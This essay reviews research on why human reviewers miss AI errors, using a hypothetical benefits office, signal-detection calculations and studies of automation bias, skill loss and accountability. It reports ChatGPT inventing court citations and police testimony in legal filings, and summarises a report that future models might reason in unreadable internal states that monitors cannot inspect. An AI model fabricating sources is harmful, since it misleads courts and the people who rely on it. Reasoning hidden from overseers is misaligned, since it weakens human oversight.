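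Reviewers trained to evaluate AI output critically can still miss its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included this training. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors given unaltered recommendations. Their top diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

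These averages probably cover all six cases, three of which came with sound advice. If so, they understate the harm done by a wrong recommendation. Some doctors also never looked at the advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT. Sánchez points out that every doctor in the trial had taken the course. The trial therefore shows that trained doctors can still be misled, but not whether untrained ones would have done worse.

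*Do as AI say* reports experiments in which physicians often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice, whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be ordinary reliance on a colleague's opinion, which is usually sensible.

Reviewers also reject good advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* concerns examinations for Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases, examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached the wrong diagnosis. In about 8%, a correct suggestion led them to correct a wrong diagnosis. An office that worries only about officers who agree too readily could easily overlook the errors they make by rejecting correct advice.

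### Borrowed figures for the benefits office

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate in a study of teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's scores and its reasons for them, along with a warning that the AI could be wrong. The researchers had deliberately replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, called planted errors. The analysis used 26 of these, each at least two points away from the AI's original score.

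The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the AI's correct scores. They objected more often to bigger errors, challenging 29% of those that were two points off and 55% of those four points off.

These figures measure whether people notice an error, not whether they correct it. The experts revised their own scores about as often when the AI was wrong (21%) as when it was right (17%). Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise bad output without changing their ratings. But the experts had scored each video before seeing the AI's score, so keeping their own score was often the right response to a planted error. When a benefits officer starts from the AI's recommendation instead, a wrong recommendation stands unless the officer acts on their doubts.

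The right answers were also less certain than in a diagnosis. One researcher set the reference scores, partly while looking at the AI's comments, and the experts' first scores agreed only moderately. Some apparent misses may have been differences of opinion, but others came from a lack of knowledge. When a biology video placed DNA copying at the wrong stage of the cell cycle, all 12 experts initially accepted the explanation, while the AI flagged it.

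Checking a claim against payslips is a different task, so officers might do much better or worse. Still, the two rates show what such a performance would mean for 10,000 claims with an AI error rate of 2%. Assume that officers correct every error they notice:

| | Officer accepts | Officer challenges |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** (9,800 claims) | 8,820 | 980 |
| **AI is wrong** (200 claims) | 112 | 88 |

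The officers catch 88 errors and miss 112. They challenge 1,068 recommendations in all, and only 88 of these challenges, about 8%, are justified. In the video study, with the same two rates, about 59% of the objections were justified, because planted errors made up roughly a quarter of the scores analyzed. The benefits officers are equally skilled in this calculation, but a much smaller share of the recommendations they review is wrong.

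The effect of a challenge then depends on what the office does with it. If an officer who disagrees replaces a grant with a refusal, or the reverse, the review removes 88 errors and creates 980, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 200 to 1,092. With a catch rate of 44%, this kind of review reduces errors only if the false-alarm rate is below 0.9%.

Suppose instead that each challenge leads to a second examination that always finds the right answer. Only the 112 missed errors remain, a reduction of 44%. At 15 minutes each, the 1,068 second examinations take 267 hours a month, or nearly two officers' full-time work. That could well be worth the time, but the 44% figure assumes that the second examination is far better than the first. The office would need a reason to believe that, such as new documents or a call to the claimant.

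### Whether reviewers learn from results

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors get better at catching wrong AI recommendations with practice, as they see the results. In the first experiment, 105 doctors treated 60 imaginary patients for an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The doctors decided whether to give each patient the drug, and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The classification was wrong, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

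The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They then rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but their average ratings were about 70 for the first and 51 for the second. In another experiment, with 118 doctors, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took the drug, so the correct rating was zero. The doctors' average ratings were 68 and 47.

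The AI's labels may have affected the evidence that the doctors saw. In the first experiment, doctors who withheld the drug from "less sensitive" patients saw fewer of them recover, which seemed to confirm the label. A benefits office could have a similar problem. When an officer upholds a refusal, the office may never learn whether the claimant qualified, so the mistake can go unnoticed if the refusal was wrong.

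Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the AI may have been reasonable. The doctors knew nothing about the disease or the drug beforehand, nobody had told them that the AI was untested, and medical training encourages doctors to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. These reasons justify the treatment decisions better than the ratings, because by the time the doctors gave the ratings, they had seen whether each of 60 patients recovered.

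Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They went back to the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis and found that the typical experiment gave people about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only ten papers included such feedback. With feedback, people and AI together tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.12), and without it slightly worse (*g* = −0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. No study directly compared feedback with no feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap.

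The doctors in Vinas and colleagues' study did get feedback, but they still made errors. The two findings are compatible because, as Berger and colleagues note, people learn less from noisy feedback. One patient's recovery is weak evidence about a drug when some patients recover without it. An officer who finds out that the AI misread a payslip gets much clearer feedback. Officers might therefore learn more than those doctors did, at least on simple income claims, if the office tells them about the errors it finds.

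### From the laboratory to the office

Catch rates measured in a laboratory may be higher or lower than those in a working office. Differences in workload probably make them higher. The heart-sound participants could replay each recording as often as they liked, and the doctors in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes for each case. An officer with a queue of claims may have far less time, and may be tired by the afternoon.

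Errors are also much more common in experiments. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong, and the doctors in Pakistan who received altered advice were given errors in half their cases. The cases can be unusual too. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used a set of mammograms in which half the women had cancer, whereas ordinary screening in the Swedish trial found it in 5 women per 1,000. People who often encounter errors have more reason to stay suspicious, so experiments probably overstate the catch rate and perhaps the false-alarm rate. Researchers may also choose errors that are easier to see than real ones. Dong and colleagues, for instance, left out any that a viewer could not verify from the video.

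A lack of consequences probably has the opposite effect. No patient suffers if a volunteer accepts a wrong suggestion, so volunteers may try less hard than they would at work. But real consequences can also give people a reason to agree with the algorithm, as they did for the Polish job-centre advisers who expected to have to explain every override. An experiment with anonymous volunteers would not reproduce that pressure.

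Experiments also withhold information that reviewers normally have. A doctor can usually examine the patient, read the history and order another test, and an officer can call the claimant. So reviewers could catch more wrong recommendations at work than in experiments, if they have time to use these sources.

Some evidence from real clinics suggests that doctors do not simply copy an AI's output. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which only some doctors saw patients with the help of a chatbot. A statistical classifier did little better than chance at telling the two groups' clinical notes apart. However, the similarity of the notes does not show how often the doctors would have caught a wrong assessment.

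## Why checking gets harder as models become more complex and more capable

People often explain missed errors by saying that modern AI is too complex to check. "Complex" can mean several different things, and each needs a different remedy. In the benefits office, any of these could stop an officer from noticing a wrong recommendation:

- *Opacity*: the officer cannot trace how the AI reached its recommendation.
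- *Too much information*: the AI shows its workings or writes a long report, and the officer cannot take it all in.
- *Rare errors*: the AI is wrong so seldom that the officer stops expecting a mistake.
- *A gap in ability*: the AI assesses claims better than the officer, who therefore cannot see where it goes wrong.
- *Lost skill*: after years of approving recommendations, the officer has forgotten how to assess a claim.

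A model's complexity makes checking harder because reviewers can't easily see how it reaches its decisions and have too much information to take in. The other problems depend on how good the model is. As it improves, its errors become rare, its ability can exceed the reviewers', and reviewers can lose their own skill. Even a very simple model could cause these problems if it performed well enough.

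### Opacity and too much information

Checking takes longer when reviewers can't see how a model reached its answer. An officer who can see that the AI used last year's payslip can find the mistake quickly. If the AI gives only its answer, the officer has to reassess the whole claim and compare the two results, and if they differ, the officer still doesn't know which is wrong. Showing reviewers how a model works should therefore help them catch its errors.

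Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this idea in four experiments with 3,800 online participants (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). People estimated the selling prices of New York flats with help from a simple formula. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat, such as floor area and distance from the subway, and everyone who had the formula saw the same predicted price. For some participants the formula used only two of the facts, and for others it used all eight. Some saw how it worked, for instance that it added $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only the predicted price.

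The important test used an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula gave bathrooms a large weight and did not adjust for this unusual combination, so its price was far too high. In the first experiment, people who saw how the formula worked corrected the price less than people who did not. The second experiment scaled the prices down to typical American levels and had the same result.

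In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they encountered the formula, and seeing its workings then made no difference. The researchers suspected that the figures on the screen had distracted people from the flat's odd layout, and that estimating the price first had drawn their attention to it. So in the fourth experiment they warned some participants that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who weren't warned, those who saw the workings again did worse than those who didn't, but the warning largely removed this difference.

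Using eight facts in the formula instead of two had little effect on how well people corrected the big mistake. But in the first two experiments, people who saw the workings of the eight-fact formula made the least accurate estimates for ordinary flats. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence that too much information does harm.

These results are evidence against the claim that opacity is the main reason people miss errors. People with the opaque formula corrected it more, apparently because they looked at the flat instead. However, the description of the flat contained everything they needed to spot the mistake. The participants were also members of the public, and anybody could work out the formula by hand. By contrast, an officer who needs to know which payslip the AI read can find the answer only in the AI's workings.

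Seeing a program's workings helped people in an experiment where the workings revealed its errors. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) asked 193 people to choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 120 missions. A program recommended one of them, but it sometimes left out a hazard, such as a thunderstorm, or miscalculated its effect. All participants saw the program's scores for each vehicle. Half also saw which hazards it had counted and how much it had added or subtracted for each, and they made faster and more accurate decisions than the other half.

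The benefit depended on how reliable the program was. It was reliable in 65% of missions for some participants and in 90% for others. People tended to reject good advice from the less reliable program, and the extra detail corrected this. It did not keep people from accepting the more reliable program's occasional bad advice, possibly because they had largely stopped checking that program's advice.

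In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from a language model that analyzed photographs and technical details together. Half the participants also saw the model's assessments based on the photographs alone and on the details alone. This group followed the overall advice more often than the others did, whether it was right or wrong. They accepted 74.7% of the correct advice, compared with 69.8% for the others, and overrode 35.8% of the wrong advice, compared with 41.9%.

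This happened only when the two partial verdicts on a car agreed. Participants took the agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. A benefits system that shows separate green ticks for income, residence and family status might reassure officers in the same way.

Other forms of transparency have also had mixed results. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that people used an automated aid better when the instructions explained simple features of how it worked, but not when the aid displayed its confidence in each case. Together, the experiments suggest that showing a system's workings helps reviewers when the workings point to the mistake and the reviewers are still looking for one.

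AI systems could also become more opaque. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* summarises a report by the institute, based on 25 expert interviews and a literature review. Many current language models write out their reasoning in readable text, but future ones might do more of it in internal states that people cannot read. The experts disagreed about whether such designs will become the norm. The report is about people who monitor AI systems for dangerous behaviour, but an officer who relies on the written reasoning would also lose it if models changed in this way.

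Even information that a reviewer understands takes time to read. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) calculates a reviewing organisation's load as the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs. A patent application with three claims and ten pages needs much less time than one with fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty references. Naito cites research showing that when promotions left patent examiners fewer hours for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

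Suppose the benefits AI starts writing a long assessment of each claim, and a proper review now takes 30 minutes instead of 15. The office would need about 34 officers instead of 17. If the load then kept growing by 30% a year, doubling capacity would postpone the problem by only 2.6 years, by Naito's arithmetic. But Naito's argument is theoretical and doesn't show whether the time needed per item is growing at all.

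### Why rare errors are easy to miss

When an AI makes fewer mistakes, reviewers tend to catch a smaller share of them. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people distinguish signals from noise, shows how this can happen even if a reviewer's ability to tell mistakes from correct decisions stays the same.

Suppose we score each recommendation by how suspicious it looks to the officer. Correct recommendations score 0 on average, and wrong ones score higher. The scores for each kind follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The two curves overlap, so some wrong recommendations look less suspicious than some correct ones.

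The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is the officer's sensitivity, written *d'* ("d-prime"). It measures how well the officer can tell wrong recommendations from right ones. If *d'* is 0, the two kinds look alike to the officer.

The officer also needs a threshold, the level of suspicion at which they challenge a recommendation. With a lower threshold, the officer catches more errors but raises more false alarms. The officer can change the threshold without getting any better or worse at judging claims.

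Suppose that *d'* is 2, half the recommendations are wrong, and the officer considers a missed error and a false alarm equally bad. The best threshold is then 1, midway between the averages. The officer flags every recommendation that scores above 1, which includes 84% of the wrong ones (the catch rate) and 16% of the correct ones (the false alarms).

Now suppose that the AI error rate is 2%, so that there are 49 correct recommendations for every wrong one. A score of 1 is as typical of wrong recommendations as of correct ones, but a claim with that score is still almost certainly correct, because correct claims are so much more common. To make as few mistakes as possible, the officer should challenge a claim only if its score is at least 49 times as typical of a wrong recommendation as of a correct one. In general, if *e* is the AI error rate, the best threshold is

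*d'*/2 + ln((1 − *e*)/*e*)/*d'*

For *d'* = 2 and *e* = 0.02, this is 2.95. Wrong recommendations score 2 on average, and only 17% of them reach 2.95. The table shows what the same officer would do with 10,000 claims at four different error rates, if every challenge reversed the decision:

| AI error rate | Wrong recommendations | Catch rate | Errors caught | False alarms | Wrong decisions after review |
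|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 84% | 4,207 | 793 | 1,586 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 46% | 461 | 161 | 700 |
| 2% | 200 | 17% | 34 | 16 | 182 |
| 1% | 100 | 10% | 10 | 5 | 95 |

The officer is equally able in every row and is not being lazy. At an AI error rate of 2%, an officer who kept the threshold at 1 would catch 168 errors but would also turn about 1,555 correct decisions into wrong ones.

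The best threshold changes if one mistake is worse than the other. If the office considers a missed error ten times as bad as a false alarm, the catch rate at a 2% error rate rises to 58%, but with about 356 false alarms. That may be worthwhile if a challenge leads only to a second look at the claim. An office that re-examines challenged claims should therefore tell its officers to object more readily than they would if their decisions were final.

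A *d'* of 2 is also fairly good. A reviewer's catch rate and false-alarm rate determine *d'*. For the experts in Dong and colleagues' video study, whose rates were 44% and 10%, *d'* was about 1.1. At a 2% error rate, an officer with that sensitivity who weighed misses and false alarms equally would catch fewer than one in a hundred errors, because hardly any claim would look suspicious enough to flag.

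By the same calculation, participants in the used-car experiment had a *d'* of about 0.3 whether or not they saw the partial verdicts. Seeing the verdicts made them less ready to object, but no better or worse at telling good advice from bad.

### What people do when targets are rare

Psychologists have studied this effect mainly in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a well-known experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

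That is a large increase, but signal detection theory predicts a larger one for somebody who weighs both mistakes equally. If the searchers made both kinds of mistake 7% of the time when targets were common, their *d'* was about 3, and with the best threshold for rare targets they would have missed about 53% of them. People apparently adjust in the direction the theory predicts, but not as far. A real officer with a *d'* of 2 may therefore catch more than the table shows, but would also raise more false alarms.

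*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one (|*g*| = 1.80), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change reliably (*g* = 0.13). It found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners. Smaller studies reported larger shifts in how much evidence people needed, which suggests that journals may have favoured striking results and that the true effect is smaller than the estimate.

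The shift was also larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people come to expect no target. Caruso and colleagues also describe classification experiments in which people who got no feedback shifted the other way, and began to count doubtful cases as targets as real ones became rarer.

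A benefits officer seldom learns whether an accepted recommendation was right, so the laboratory figures may overstate the effect in an office. If an office does give its officers feedback, telling them after every claim that the AI was right might make them more complacent.

Not everyone agrees that the threshold is the main cause. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If they are right, telling officers to object more readily will achieve little, because an officer who isn't paying attention has no suspicion to act on.

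Adding reviewers does not necessarily help either. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, people found no more of the rare targets when they searched in pairs or were forced to answer more slowly. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones, and the majority verdict of seven students missed even more.

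Majority voting makes a group more accurate only if its members are usually right. If three officers each catch 17% of errors, and their judgements are independent, a majority vote will catch only about 8% of errors. Sending a claim for a second look whenever any officer objects would catch about 43%. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, since officers who read the same file are likely to miss the same things.

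All this evidence comes from people looking at images, often for a few seconds each. Reading a benefits claim is slower and depends more on reasoning. The statistical argument applies to any uncertain judgement, but we can't infer an officer's catch rate from experiments on X-rays and blood cells.

### Why a sensible reviewer checks less

The signal detection calculation assumes that the officer checks every claim equally carefully, but people also check less carefully when they expect to find nothing. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more of an automated system's failures when it failed more often. Even then, they did worse than people who did the task without automation.

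*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) shows mathematically that checking less can be reasonable. Suppose that a reviewer is more likely to find an error the longer they look, but each extra minute improves their chances by less than the one before. The reviewer wants to minimise the total time everybody spends, including time lost later to missed errors. At some point, another minute of checking saves less than a minute of that later time.

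In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and a missed error takes up 600 minutes of people's time later. Checking is worthwhile only if the AI error rate is above 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, the reviewer should check each case for about 12 minutes. If it is wrong in 2%, about 4 minutes is enough.

Replacing an AI that is wrong in 10% of cases with one that is wrong in 2% would save eight minutes a claim but prevent no additional errors, because the reviewer would catch 58% of mistakes instead of 92%. With either AI, about 0.85% of the final decisions would be wrong, or 85 a month in the benefits office. Final decisions become more accurate only when the AI's own error rate falls below 0.85%, and by then the reviewer has no reason to check.

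The result depends on whether the benefits office counts claimants' time as well as its own. Claimants would spend many of the 600 minutes on phone calls and appeals, so if the office counted only its own time, it would check less than the calculated amount. To check more, it would have to pay staff to stay vigilant even though they would seldom find anything.

Lijo tested these predictions only on an AI reviewer, which was given business briefs drafted by another AI, each with nine figures to check. When the instructions gave the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When they gave a tenth of the true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. People might respond less sharply, since they are rarely given an explicit error rate.

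### An AI that outperforms its reviewer

Vaccaro and colleagues found that when an AI is more accurate than people, adding people to the process usually makes the results worse. It is still unclear what will happen as the gap in ability widens.

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave professional tasks to more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Some worked alone, and the others could use one of 13 language models. Experienced professionals graded the results from 0 to 7, and a grade of 5 or more doubled the participant's pay. For tasks that consisted of analysis and writing, such as interpreting the results of a statistical test, the graders also scored the models' unaided work.

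Each tenfold increase in training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, raised the grade of the models' own work by 0.51 points, and the best models scored above 6. People working alone averaged 3.52. People working with a model averaged about 4.35, and which model they used made no detectable difference (p ≈ 0.85).

Participants improved on the work of the weakest models, which scored between 3.3 and 3.7 alone, but those using the strongest models handed in worse work than the models would have produced alone. Merali suggests that people can improve a model's output only if it is not much better than their own work. The participants may also have used the models badly, for example by asking for help with only part of a task.

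This experiment measured the quality of finished work, not how well participants caught errors. Nobody planted mistakes in the models' answers or recorded which mistakes the participants noticed, so their catch rate could have risen, fallen or stayed the same as the models improved. A consultant who corrected every false figure in a draft could still get a lower score for a dull report than one who missed a false figure. The participants were also writing reports, whereas a reviewer decides whether to accept something already complete.

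An experiment by the economist Fabrizio Dell'Acqua comes closer to the reviewer's job because each case had a right answer. He had 181 recruiters assess 44 job applications, some with the help of an AI. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) reports that recruiters were right about 72% of the time without AI, 75% with an AI that was right 75% of the time, and 74% with one that was right 85% of the time. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each application.

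Collins doubts that all of this would replicate. The researcher gave the two AIs different descriptions as well as different accuracy figures, so the wording may have influenced the recruiters. The main difference between the groups was also barely statistically significant, and it appeared in a measure based on the recruiters' confidence, not in their raw accuracy. Collins has more faith in the finding about time and effort.

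People should spend less time on work that an AI does well, so reduced effort is not always a problem. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) use a mathematical model to work out when it becomes a problem. In the model, a worker with limited time decides how much to spend on each project. More effort makes a project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. If the worker judges the AI's ability correctly, a larger and better AI always improves the total result, because the worker can safely move on sooner.

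A worker who overrates the AI cuts back their own effort too much. Over some range of AI sizes, this does more harm than the better AI does good, and total performance falls as the AI grows. A worker who underrates the AI still gains from a larger one, but more slowly. Overrating is the more dangerous mistake, so the benefits office has a reason to tell its officers the error rate measured on their own claims rather than the figure in the supplier's brochure. Qi and Wang have not tested their model on real workers.

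### Losing the skill to review

An officer who approves recommendations all day gets little practice at assessing claims. Bauer (2026) argues in *The Institutional Window* that this problem grows as AI improves. In Bauer's mathematical model, people keep their skill only by working through cases themselves, and they learn only from cases in which the AI fails. As the AI fails less often, they have to work through more cases to encounter enough failures.

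Bauer expresses this in a formula for *h*, the share of cases that people must work through to keep their skill constant:

*h* = *γ*/(*φπ* + *γ*)

Here *π* is the share of cases in which the AI fails, *φ* is how fast people learn from failures, and *γ* is how fast they forget. The formula balances what people learn from the cases they work through (*φπh*) against what they forget because of the cases they only approve (*γ*(1 − *h*)). Bauer estimates that software developers, whose AI fails in 30% of cases, must work through 75% of all cases, and that radiologists, whose AI fails in 10%, must work through 92%.

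If benefits officers learned and forgot at about the same rates, an AI error rate of 2% would require them to work through about 98% of claims. The AI would then save them almost no work. An office unwilling to do this would have to let its officers lose skill or find another way to train them.

The formula depends heavily on the assumption that people learn only when the AI fails. An officer who works out a difficult claim and then finds that the AI agrees has surely had some practice too. If officers learned as much from these cases as from the AI's failures, the AI error rate would drop out of the formula, and better AI would not require more practice. People probably learn how to assess a claim from ordinary cases, but they may learn what the AI's mistakes look like only from its failures.

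There is some evidence that people's skills decline after they start using AI. Bauer cites an observational study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, which are examinations of the bowel. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) 28.4% of the time before they started using AI in other colonoscopies and 22.4% of the time afterwards. Other researchers dispute that AI caused the fall, and the journal has published a correction. The study measured how often doctors found adenomas themselves, not how well they reviewed an AI's findings, but a doctor who has become worse at finding adenomas would presumably also be worse at noticing that an AI had missed one.

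### What an explainable model would change

Suppose that the benefits office could buy an AI whose every step an officer could follow. This would remove opacity, but it would not necessarily remove the other obstacles, and the evidence for them varies:

| Cause | How well established | With a fully explainable model |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | Experiments on showing workings have mixed results | Disappears |
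| Too much information | Experiments show that it can distract people; the growth of reviewers' workload is mostly argued | Remains, and may get worse |
| Rare errors | Many experiments on visual search; only modelled for claims like those in the benefits office | Remains |
| Gap in ability | Experiments show that people fail to benefit from better AI; the harm from overrating it is modelled | Shrinks if steps are easy to check |
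| Lost skill | One disputed observational study; the link with rarer failures is modelled | Remains |

Explanations would do most to narrow the gap in ability, because checking a step can be much easier than thinking of it. An officer who could not have found the relevant exception in a 300-page rulebook can still read the paragraph the AI cites and see whether it fits the claim. Explanations help less with judgements that do not divide into steps, such as whether a claimant had a good enough reason for missing a deadline.

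Errors would still be rare if the model explained its decisions, so an officer would have little reason to expect one in any particular claim. Explanations also would not give the officer practice, unless the officer worked out an answer before reading them. Reviewers may therefore miss most errors even if their organisation demands an explainable model.

Better AI is still worth having. In the table of 10,000 claims, reducing the AI error rate from 10% to 1% reduces wrong decisions after review from 700 to 95. But the officer's review then prevents only 5 wrong decisions instead of 300, and the office still pays someone to read every claim.

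## Making a named person answerable for each decision

An office that pays someone to read every claim can also make that person answer for the result. In the benefits office, each decision would carry the name of the officer who made it. The officer would record why the claimant does or does not qualify. If the decision turned out to be wrong, the officer would face consequences such as a talk with a manager, a poor appraisal or, after serious neglect, dismissal.

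An officer who has to write that the March payslip shows an income of £1,150, below the limit, must either read the payslip or make up a figure that anyone could later check against it. An officer can write "recommendation accepted" without reading anything. The recorded reason loses its value if the AI drafts it and the officer only signs. Cummings warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that accountability could erode if computers weaken their users' sense of responsibility. Signing their own name to a refusal makes it harder for officers to feel that "the system" refused the claimant.

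Reviewing each decision can correct a mistake before the decision takes effect, which a later sample check cannot do. It also gives the claimant a named officer to question. A sampling team could tell the claimant only that the AI is right 98 times in 100, which does not justify refusing this particular claim.

All this assumes that the officer examined the claim, and a signature does not prove that.

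### Whether accountability makes people check

Much of the evidence comes from flight simulators. Skitka, in *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 students steered a simulated aircraft while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that alerted them when something needed a response, but it gave no alert for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the researchers had told them that the gauges, unlike the aid, were always right. Over all 100 events, students with the aid still did better than those without it.

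Skitka, Mosier and Burdick then tested whether accountability reduces such errors, in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Participants held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors of both kinds. Accountability for other goals did not help. So an officer who answers to managers mainly for the number of claims cleared would probably check no better than one who isn't held accountable at all.

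The result was weaker with professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated routes on which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they already felt accountable for how they used the automation did double-check it more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only by looking through the data afterwards. Feeling accountable may have made these pilots more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots are also already responsible for their passengers' lives at work, so an extra instruction in a simulator may have added little.

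Few other experiments exist to settle the matter. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, notes that most accountability research is about how people deal with each other, and that it is unclear how far it applies to people working with machines. In their review of this research, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people think harder if they learn, before making up their minds, that they will have to justify themselves, and if they do not know what their audience wants to hear. When they do know, they tend to say it. So if benefits officers believe that their managers want them to agree with the AI, making the officers more accountable could make them agree more.

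### Answering for the process or for the outcome

An officer who answers for the outcome is judged by whether the decision was right, while one who answers for the process has to show that they reviewed the claim properly. A careful officer may still be wrong, for example by granting a claim based on a well-forged payslip, and a careless officer who signs everything will be right 98% of the time.

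Outcomes are a poor way to tell these officers apart. An officer who spends 15 minutes on each claim reviews 588 a month, and the AI is wrong in about 12 of them. If the careful officer catches half of the errors and raises no false alarms, 6 wrong decisions remain instead of 12, so this officer is right 99% of the time. Luck could easily hide that difference, and the office will not discover every wrong decision. But a manager who asks which documents an officer opened, what income they calculated and why they agreed with the AI can often spot the careless officer from a single file, even one where the AI was right.

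Judging people only by outcomes can also make it rational for them to stop checking. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and verify the result, or give it to an AI without checking. The worker weighs the personal benefit of success against the effort. The employer sees only whether the task succeeded, and may lose more from a failure than the worker does. In the model, some workers therefore verify less than the employer would want, even if they have no automation bias and judge the AI accurately. A small improvement in the AI can also make a worker go straight from doing the task by hand to delegating it without checking.

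Blame for outcomes can push officers towards the AI's answer in another way. Suppose an officer gets three times as much blame for a wrong override as for a wrong acceptance, because the officer can blame the system for a wrong acceptance. An officer trying to minimise blame will then override only when more than 75% sure that the AI is wrong. The office could remove this bias by giving officers no more blame for a well-reasoned override that turns out badly than for a well-reasoned acceptance that does.

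Officers can fake process accountability by opening every document without reading any and pasting in a stock reason. Tidy paperwork also does nothing for a claimant who was wrongly refused. Still, the office would do better to judge its officers mainly by how they review, and to treat a wrong outcome as a reason to look at the file rather than as proof of fault.

### Lawyers who sign invented citations

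Lawyers have long been personally answerable for each court filing. A lawyer signs the filing, owes the court a professional duty to check it, and can be fined or suspended for failing to do so. A lawyer can easily check that a cited case exists by looking it up. Yet lawyers keep filing documents that cite cases invented by language models.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. One lawyer researched the law with ChatGPT, and a colleague signed the resulting document without reading any of the cases it cited, at least six of which did not exist. When the court asked for the decisions, the lawyers supplied texts that ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

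Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, collects court decisions about such material. It listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 by 10 October, the latter figure according to Vaquill, a legal data company that analysed it. Of the 1,492 American cases, 885 involve people representing themselves, who have no professional licence to lose. Another 587 involve lawyers. Only 18 of these date from 2023 and 2024 combined, compared with 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to 10 October. They include a murder appeal in which ChatGPT invented police testimony, as *The Jerusalem Post* reports in *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

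The database shows that a signature and a threat of punishment do not guarantee that people check, even when checking is simple. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* points out that the problem persists despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses. The numbers don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many lawyers used AI and checked its work, or how many invented cases went unnoticed. More lawyers use AI than in 2023, and courts may have become better at spotting its mistakes. Without sanctions there might have been many more such filings.

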